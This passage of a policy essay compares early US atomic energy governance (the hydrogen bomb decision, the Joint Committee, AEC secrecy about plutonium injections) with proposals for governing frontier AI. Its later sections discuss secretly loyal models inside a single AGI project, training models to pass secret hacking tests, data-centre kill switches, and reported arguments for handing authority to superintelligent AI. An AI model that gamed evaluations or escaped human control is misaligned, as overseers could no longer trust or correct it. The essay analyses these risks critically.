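Part of the pressure for a quick decision came from Brien McMahon, who chaired the Joint Committee again after the Democrats won back Congress. A subcommittee had returned enthusiastic from visits to Berkeley and Los Alamos, and he planned to call the full committee into closed session. McMahon, who had led the fight for civilian control in 1946, was urging the President to build a bigger bomb than the generals had ever had, while three of the five civilian commissioners urged the President to wait. Truman complained that the military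 establishment was "blitzing" him into it, but according to History Today, he had little real doubt about what he would have to decide.

### Truman's decision

On 31 January 1950 Truman discussed the hydrogen bomb with the National Security Council's special committee and announced his decision the same day. *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) is only a few sentences long. Truman said he had directed the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He did not say how powerful the weapon might be, or that his scientific advisers and most of the commissioners had opposed it.

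Truman (1950) was more exact in a private letter to Lilienthal that day. He told the AEC to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the AEC and the Defense Department. He also ordered that no more official information come out without his approval.

*NSC 68*, the National Security Council's review of American strategy that Truman ordered at the same time, quotes the special committee's question whether a programme that began by testing feasibility "prejudges the more fundamental decisions" about keeping and using the weapon if it worked. The programme very likely did prejudge them, because once the laboratories had spent years on a bomb and shown that it worked, a President would have found it hard to give it up. The United States exploded its first thermonuclear device in November 1952.

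By the standard of 1945, this decision was accountable. Truman had won an election in his own right, he had the opposing arguments in writing, and he announced his choice under his own name, so voters who disliked it knew whom to blame. But they could judge only the result, because he had withheld the arguments he rejected. Withholding them did little to keep secret that the weapon might exist, since newspapers had already printed something about it, including a long article on 18 January.

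A fuller statement would probably not have changed the outcome, since the Soviet bomb had frightened the country and most people would presumably have wanted the hydrogen bomb. But it would have required Truman to explain in public why he thought Conant, Oppenheimer and Fermi were wrong. The government did not declassify most of their report until 1974. In 1972, Hewlett and Duncan still had to omit from their official history the numbers needed to fully evaluate the debates over weapon requirements.

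Secrecy also made dissent riskier for the advisers. In 1954, at a hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, the AEC's lawyer questioned him closely about the advice of October 1949. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* prints an exchange in which he had to admit that he had put his name to the words "a super bomb should never be produced". He lost his clearance. Pike fared better, with the Senate approving his nomination for another term in July 1950 by 55 votes to 24, according to Voteview.

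### The Joint Committee in practice

Most members of Congress depended on the Joint Committee to question the AEC for them. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*, a 2004 history of the committee, describes it as fairly passive until late 1949 and increasingly powerful afterwards. (The title refers to the inquiry into the attacks of September 2001, which had suggested the committee as a model for overseeing the intelligence agencies.)

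Congress kept adding to its powers.

| Year | What the committee gained |
|---|---|
| 1951 | The AEC had to put any exchange of restricted data with another country before the committee for 30 days, so that Congress could block it |
| 1954 | The Defense Department also had to keep it fully informed, and it could classify its own papers; new AEC construction and land purchases needed legislation, which it wrote |
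| 1957 | The requirement for legislation covered more of the AEC's programme |
| 1963 | The requirement covered everything the AEC did |

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had about 20 staff, while the law allowed most committees ten. It reported the same bill to both houses, so the House and Senate seldom had differences to settle. When they did, the committee's own members made up the conference that settled them. The committee also used its influence over appointments. John McCone became chairman of the AEC in 1958 only after assuring the committee that he shared its view of how to run the agency.

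Some of this oversight was excellent. The committee demanded information while decisions were still open, and it could refuse a President. When Strauss, as chairman, withheld information, saying he was Eisenhower's confidential adviser, the committee fought him for years, and in 1958 Strauss turned down a second term. The seven legislators who knew about the Manhattan Project during the war could not have exercised this kind of oversight.

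But the other members of Congress were not much better informed than in 1944. Stuart Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years without knowing how many nuclear weapons the country had, and learned only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. Members who lacked the facts tended to follow the committee, and Congress usually saw a single finished bill instead of a choice between competing ones. Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal concluded in their 1961 study of the committee that it was largely "exempt from congressional control and from direct accountability to Congress".

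Green and Rosenthal also thought the committee's "positive sense of mission" set it apart. Its members wanted more atomic energy, both military and civil, and often pushed the AEC to go faster. Some observers credit them with the decision to build the hydrogen bomb. One member, Representative Craig Hosmer, complained in 1960 that there was "only a shadowy and blurred understanding" of which policies the committee decided and which the AEC decided. The arrangement suited the AEC, which, according to Power Magazine, used the committee as protection against the White House. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry".

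That criticism was harsh on people who had often fought the AEC, but they mostly fought it for doing too little. An overseer with that outlook is unlikely to ask whether a reactor is safe enough or a bomb is worth building. Ordinary committees also become attached to the programmes they oversee, but journalists, rival committees and outside experts can usually correct them. Hardly anyone else had the information needed to do this for the AEC's secret work.

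### The plutonium injections

Doctors working for the Manhattan Project had injected plutonium into hospital patients to find out how the body absorbed and excreted it. In 1994 President Bill Clinton set up the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate such work between 1944 and 1974. A chapter of its report, *The AEC's Reaction*, describes what the new civilian agency did when it learned of the injections.

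In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been the project's deputy medical director, recommended releasing a paper on two of the patients because nothing in it went beyond what the rules allowed. On 28 February 1947 an AEC declassification officer refused. He thought it unlikely that the doctors had acted without the patients' consent, but the paper did not mention consent. He wrote that its "coldly scientific manner" would have a very poor effect on the public, and that the government might face "a devastating lawsuit". The AEC restored the paper's restricted classification at the end of March.

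Several officials at the Argonne laboratory near Chicago told the AEC that releasing the paper would not harm the national interest. One of them was J. J. Nickson, who had co-written the paper and signed the Franck Report. The AEC still refused to release it. A fuller 1950 study, whose data shaped safety rules for plutonium workers, remained closed to the public until 1971.

The officer made his decision between two of the Senate's hearings on Lilienthal. While senators were publicly asking whether the chairman was fit for his post, his agency was hiding information far more relevant to that question than his parents' birthplace.

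To its credit, the AEC also set rules that year for experiments on patients. In April its General Manager, Carroll Wilson, required that future experiments offer some hope of helping the patient, and that two doctors certify in writing that the patient understood and was willing. In November he asked for the patient's own "informed consent in writing". The Army had left no such rules. But the AEC hardly circulated its rules even among its own researchers, and it used them as a reason for more secrecy. None of the 17 injections given before April had met the rules, so publishing the results would have embarrassed the agency.

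The Advisory Committee concluded in the *ACHRE Report*'s chapter on secrecy that the AEC told the public it kept secrets only for national security, while privately citing public relations and legal liability as reasons. Officials sometimes denied that the AEC experimented on people, and researchers used a cover story to collect the bones of stillborn babies for studies of fallout. The committee accepted that some secrecy was justified and that the AEC had seldom classified the mere existence of research on human subjects. In a passage quoted in AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995), it judged that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and the dishonesty that followed.

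The commissioners were civilians, and an unusually strong congressional committee watched them. This did not help the patients, because the people who could have complained did not know what had happened, and the officials who knew decided what to release. The scientists had predicted this in their petition of October 1945, although they were writing about the May–Johnson bill.

### Why Congress abolished the AEC

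Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 to encourage private companies to build reactors. The AEC now had to promote nuclear power and make sure it was safe. When commercial reactors began to operate in large numbers, safety groups argued that no agency could do both jobs honestly, because an official who had spent years persuading companies to build reactors would be slow to announce that one was dangerous.

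The AEC had also lost much of the public's trust. *Security Classification of Information* attributes this partly to unnecessary secrecy about fallout from the bomb tests of the 1950s and 1960s. By the early 1970s, some members of the Joint Committee had doubts about nuclear power themselves. The government had a further reason for change after the 1973 oil crisis, because it wanted one agency to develop every kind of energy. The law of October 1974 created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and gave the rest of the AEC's work, including the weapons programme, to a new Energy Research and Development Administration.

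Three days before President Ford signed that law, the House gave another committee the job of reviewing civil nuclear energy. Congress abolished the Joint Committee in 1977. These changes dealt with the conflict of interest by separating the promoters from the regulators, and with the monopoly of information by giving more committees oversight. The promoters remained responsible for bombs, and outsiders still learned little about the weapons work.

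### Dahl, Scarry and the case for secrecy

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process* (1953) that secrecy left so few people able to take part in atomic policy that it no longer resembled ordinary democratic politics. According to the Substack writer johnw, Oppenheimer called on the government in the July 1953 issue of *Foreign Affairs* to be candid with Americans about what the arms race meant.

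Dahl returned to the subject in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), where he compared the way the United States governed these weapons to Plato's idea of guardianship, rule by the few who know best. He objected that someone can know how a weapon works without knowing what risks a country should run or how many deaths a threat is worth. Such choices need moral judgement, and experts have no more of that than other people. He thought citizens were not yet well prepared to make these choices, and he wanted institutions that would help prepare them.

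The decision to develop the hydrogen bomb only partly fits Dahl's account of rule by experts, because most of the expert advisers opposed the bomb and elected politicians overruled them. But secrecy let Truman and McMahon act rather like guardians themselves, since voters had to trust that they had weighed the arguments properly.

Elaine Scarry, a literary scholar at Harvard, went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that a weapon with which one person can kill millions is incompatible with democratic government. In an ordinary war, Congress has to vote and then many soldiers have to agree to fight. Using nuclear weapons requires very few people's consent, and Scarry's remedy is to get rid of them. She relied partly on the Second Amendment, the constitutional right to bear arms, which she read as spreading military power across the population. Few lawyers would accept that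 reading, but her argument about consent does not depend on it and applies to a civilian President as much as to a general.

Defenders of the AEC could say that it had little choice about secrecy. It could not safely have published the size of its small stockpile in 1947, or the design of a bomb so that voters could assess it. *Born Secret* calls secrecy and the democratic process "fundamentally inconsistent", which is too sweeping, because people can debate whether to build a weapon without knowing how to make one. The commissioners made the same point about the Super in 1949. Protecting designs and stockpile numbers did not require Truman to hide his advisers' objections, or the AEC to hide the injections.

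The AEC's defenders could also claim that civilians managed the bomb more cautiously than soldiers would have. Under Lilienthal, the AEC did resist giving the military custody of the weapons, and it advised, by three votes to two, against developing the hydrogen bomb. But Dean and Strauss were also civilians, and under them the AEC built hydrogen bombs and transferred most of the stockpile to the military.

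## What the precedent is taken to show about AI

Some people who write about governing artificial intelligence (AI) want the United States to run another Manhattan Project, and others want Congress to create something like the AEC. They focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which come mostly from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost any intellectual work a person can, and superintelligence, which would far outperform people.

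In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials in Washington would be asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. The same year, a commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025). The paper gives security as one reason for the government to take part, since companies alone may be unable to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model.

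The Manhattan Project is a poor example of government security, because Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos while the Army was guarding it. Anyone who proposes a similar project for AI also needs to explain who would oversee it, since only seven legislators knew what the Manhattan Project was for.

An article in The National Interest (2025) instead uses the 1946 Act and its 1954 revision as a model, crediting them with letting private companies develop nuclear technology "safely and securely" under a single federal regulator. But Congress abolished that regulator in 1974, partly because it had also been promoting the industry. An AI agency that had to keep the country ahead of China and also hold back dangerous models would have the same conflict.

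Others would use the Department of Energy, a successor to the AEC. Poneman (2024) points out in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that the department still hires companies and universities to run its laboratories, much as Groves hired DuPont, and has almost 80 years' experience of keeping nuclear secrets. A bill introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025 would have put a testing programme for advanced AI in the department. It would have fined developers at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying.

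Campaigners have also found predecessors in this history. *Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories* likens Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who now warn about it, to Szilard and Fermi. The comparison fits Szilard, but Fermi is a strange choice for 1945, when he advised using the bomb on Japan and found the May–Johnson bill acceptable. He did call the hydrogen bomb evil four years later.

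Academic work is more cautious. Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) studied the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about controlling other technologies. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns that history "does not provide blueprints" and notes that governments adopted the controls on nuclear weapons that they could agree on, rather than the most foolproof ones.

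### One project or several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, finds some good reasons for Western governments to combine AI companies' efforts into one project. The companies would stop racing each other, which might leave more time for safety, and thieves would have fewer systems to attack. But China might respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal the models' weights.

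Forethought thinks a single project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate too much power. If the project had no rivals, few outsiders would have the skill or incentive to expose malpractice. Someone inside could also more easily build a model that was secretly loyal to a small group. Lawmakers could impose checks on the project, but Forethought warns that these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and so easy to reverse. Civilians gradually lost custody of the bombs, which supports this worry.

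Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* also sketches a project that the United States would share with its allies. It is modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to the chip industry. The members would ban the training of frontier models outside the project and hire one or more companies to build AGI inside it.

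The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore block any major decision but would need partners with roughly another 15% to approve one.

Britain had a similar right of consent over the atomic bomb and lost it, but this version would be harder to take away because it would be in a public treaty and shared by several governments. Leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that could shut down the project's data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights. Forethought concedes that the United States might not accept the switches, and the plan's author has become more hesitant about the whole idea since first writing it.

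The draft treaty does not define "deploy", and the plan described in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) lets the United States "call the shots day to day". If the company used a finished model inside the project to design its successor, American officials could call this ordinary research and approve it with their own votes. The partners could then stop the project from selling a model but not from using it to build a far more powerful one.

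### The government withdraws a model

In 2026 the American government began to influence which AI models the public could use, without a new law from Congress. In April Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. Reddy explains in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told the national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking skills and design a framework for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review. The review could last up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order expressly ruled out a mandatory licence.

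Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) described the action as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable, but it led Anthropic to withdraw both models from everyone. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had asked it to do so.

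Anthropic's models returned on 1 July, and OpenAI got approval for a broad launch a week later. In early August the administration reportedly finished its framework but refused to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had access to it.

Conner had made the fuller case against the system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects that the President now controls the release of frontier models alone and in near-total secrecy. Officials could, for instance, secretly give the Republican Party early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. The government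 was also in court with Anthropic at the time over the military's use of the company's models, which gave people reason to question the government's motives.

Writers with quite different politics agree that the scheme is not really voluntary. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it an involuntary system of preapproval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it the worst kind of licensing, because it is arbitrary and comes after the fact. According to Transformer, even Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, though not in this way.

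The June action was both civilian control and a political decision, because officials under an elected President chose which risks to accept. But voters could not judge the decision without knowing what rule Anthropic had broken or what the tests had found. Stimson exercised much the same kind of civilian control when he secretly removed Kyoto from the target list.

Conner wants Congress to give the President a temporary power to restrict an AI model, with compulsory disclosure, review by the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule him. This resembles the 1946 Act, under which the President decided how many bombs to make and the Joint Committee had a right to be informed. The Joint Committee later became an enthusiastic supporter of the industry it oversaw, so it would be wise to give the information to more than one committee.

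### What carries over

The people who advise governments about AI often have a stake in it. In June 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law on frontier AI, in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan 2026) examines the proposal provision by provision, as such documents should be examined. The War Department likewise had a stake in atomic energy when it wrote the first bill on the subject, and Truman endorsed that bill before looking at it closely.

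Excluding everyone with a stake would leave a government with few people who understand the models. A better remedy is to make sure it hears from insiders who disagree. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed a bill to ban superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Unlike Franck's group, which had to leave its report with an assistant, these employees could put their names to a public statement.

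AI releases can also go ahead by default. On paper, a company that gives the government a model for 30 days can then release it even if nobody has finished testing it, much as the bombing of Japan could continue without anyone approving the next bomb. This default is sensible for most software but much harder to defend for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because withdrawing the model would not undo the mistake.

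Secrecy is another parallel. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* includes the complaint that most people who work at AI laboratories have no security clearance, so they cannot find out how the government reviews their own models. The scientists who petitioned Congress in October 1945 also worried about rules that outsiders could not examine. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass them. But the government could publish which models it reviews, who decides and how a company can appeal.

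The old choice between a strong manager and an accountable board has changed somewhat. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes a new cabinet department advised by a board of AI experts. Its secretary would have at least as much day-to-day power as the administrator in the May–Johnson bill, but could be dismissed by the President. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect the members of an AI commission from dismissal either. A secretary and a commission would thus both depend on the President, and would differ mostly in what they had to tell Congress and the public.

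### Where the comparison breaks down

In 1946 Congress was deciding which part of the government should control plants and bombs the government already owned, whereas private companies own the leading AI models. In March 2026 Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, was asked whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Defense Department access to an AGI. She said no and added, "We control which models we deploy", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Three months later OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so its control was less complete than she suggested.

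Private ownership means that people who don't answer to voters can make choices about public risk, whereas even Groves answered to the Secretary of War and the President. Ownership also gives companies legal defences that the Manhattan District never had. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights are constitutionally protected speech, but that any licensing law should protect free speech regardless. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating models whose weights anyone can download. The conflict with free speech has a partial precedent in 1946, when Congress made scientists' own ideas secret from the moment they were conceived.

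The physical differences between fissionable material and AI models matter even more. The AEC could lock fissionable material in a vault and count it. A thief can copy a model, leaving the original in place, and then make unlimited further copies. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints.

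The nearest thing to uranium is therefore the hardware that trains and runs the models. Forethought's treaty would require approval for any training run above 10<sup>27</sup> operations, but Forethought expects to revise that limit as programmers find ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Inspectors who counted chips would know roughly how much a country could build, but they would not know what it had built or how many copies existed.

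Deployment is also harder to identify than the use of a bomb. Marshall could stop the third atomic bomb with one sentence because a crew had to carry it to a city and drop it. An AI company releases successive versions, changes them after release, and lets its own staff use models that it never releases to the public. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports that some employees of top companies think certain models are too powerful ever to release. A government that examines models only before release would never see such models, though a company could still use them to do research or build their successors.

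Sanders and Casar tried to close this gap. Their bill would ban the deployment of superintelligent AI inside or outside a company, and would pause work on advanced AI until the new department had written its rules. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. Offenders could get up to 20 years in prison, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

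It also shows how hard AI is to define in law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that the bill bans any system with a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the listed traits include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. Reason is right that the bill would outlaw existing systems, since its sponsors say that today's models can automate research.

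The bill also defines superintelligence loosely, as any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released a model called Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said could be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Legislators in 1946, by contrast, knew what an atomic bomb was, though they admitted in the Act that the effects of civilian atomic energy "cannot now be determined".

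### Should developers or experts decide?

Developers have a strong case for deciding when to deploy their own models. They have usually tested a model for months, and they can correct many faults quickly after release. Politicians who had to approve every version would either delay all of them or sign whatever their staff gave them. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that the limits imposed in June could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. The government may also abuse its power, and a President who controls every developer can do more damage by favouring friends than a single company with several rivals can.

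Someone who distrusts AI companies might prefer to have independent experts, who don't own shares in the companies or run for office, measure what a model can do and refuse it a licence if it is too dangerous. Vannevar Bush had a similar reason for wanting an atomic commission that politicians could not easily pressure.

These are good arguments for letting specialists run the tests and manage the releases. But testers might find that a model would speed up medical research and also give terrorists a slightly better chance of making a dangerous virus. Robert Dahl's objection to leaving nuclear weapons to experts applies here, because the testers' expertise does not qualify them to decide how much of that extra danger the public should accept. The Scientific Panel faced the same problem in June 1945, when it advised using the bomb on Japan and then said it had no special competence in politics.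 A company has an even weaker claim to decide, since it earns money from the release while people who never bought the product share the risk.

Elected politicians need not approve every version of an AI model. Congress could set limits on dangerous abilities in advance and have independent testers measure models against them. A company could release a model below the limits without approval, but above them a named official would have to approve the release and publish the reasons. The limits would also have to cover internal use. Congress divided the work between the President and the commissioners in roughly this way in 1946.

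Such a system would depend on the tests, which are much less exact than a count of bombs. Officials could also still set the limits badly. But companies might prefer it to what they have now. By late June some people in the industry were longing for the kind of regulation that former president Joe Biden had favoured, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

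### Leaving decisions to AI

If expertise gave people the right to decide, an AI that knew more than any person would have the strongest claim to that right. Mills reported in November 2026 that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once it is safe. On this view, it would be irrational or even unethical to keep people in charge when an AI could demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than they could. Supporters draw a comparison with self-driving cars, which they say people should accept once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

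Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", but that in many cases they should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. According to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, he called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by Mills's report, which it had published.

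Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea". Amodei replied, without naming anyone, that rival executives used such phrases while building much the same products. He had a point, since OpenAI also sells systems that do more and more work without supervision.

Amodei's distinction is close to the one between political and managerial decisions, and it has the same problem. An AI can drive a car after people have decided how safe it must be, but an AI that allocates hospital beds is both completing a task and deciding whose life to put first. The managers of the Manhattan Project made a similar judgement when they chose where to build their reactors. In a 2024 essay, Amodei described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in people. That would be governing by almost any definition, although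 he added that the AI's judgement could derive from human values.

People could also lose control without deciding to give it up. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that in five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Each decision to rely on an AI might be reasonable, as most of the transfers of atomic bombs to the armed forces were.

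According to Responsible Statecraft, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York has introduced a bill to limit the use of AI in launching nuclear weapons, in domestic surveillance and in autonomous weapons. The bill would not restrict systems used for "so-called defensive purposes". This is a large exception, because Eisenhower first let officers use nuclear weapons without his approval in air defence.
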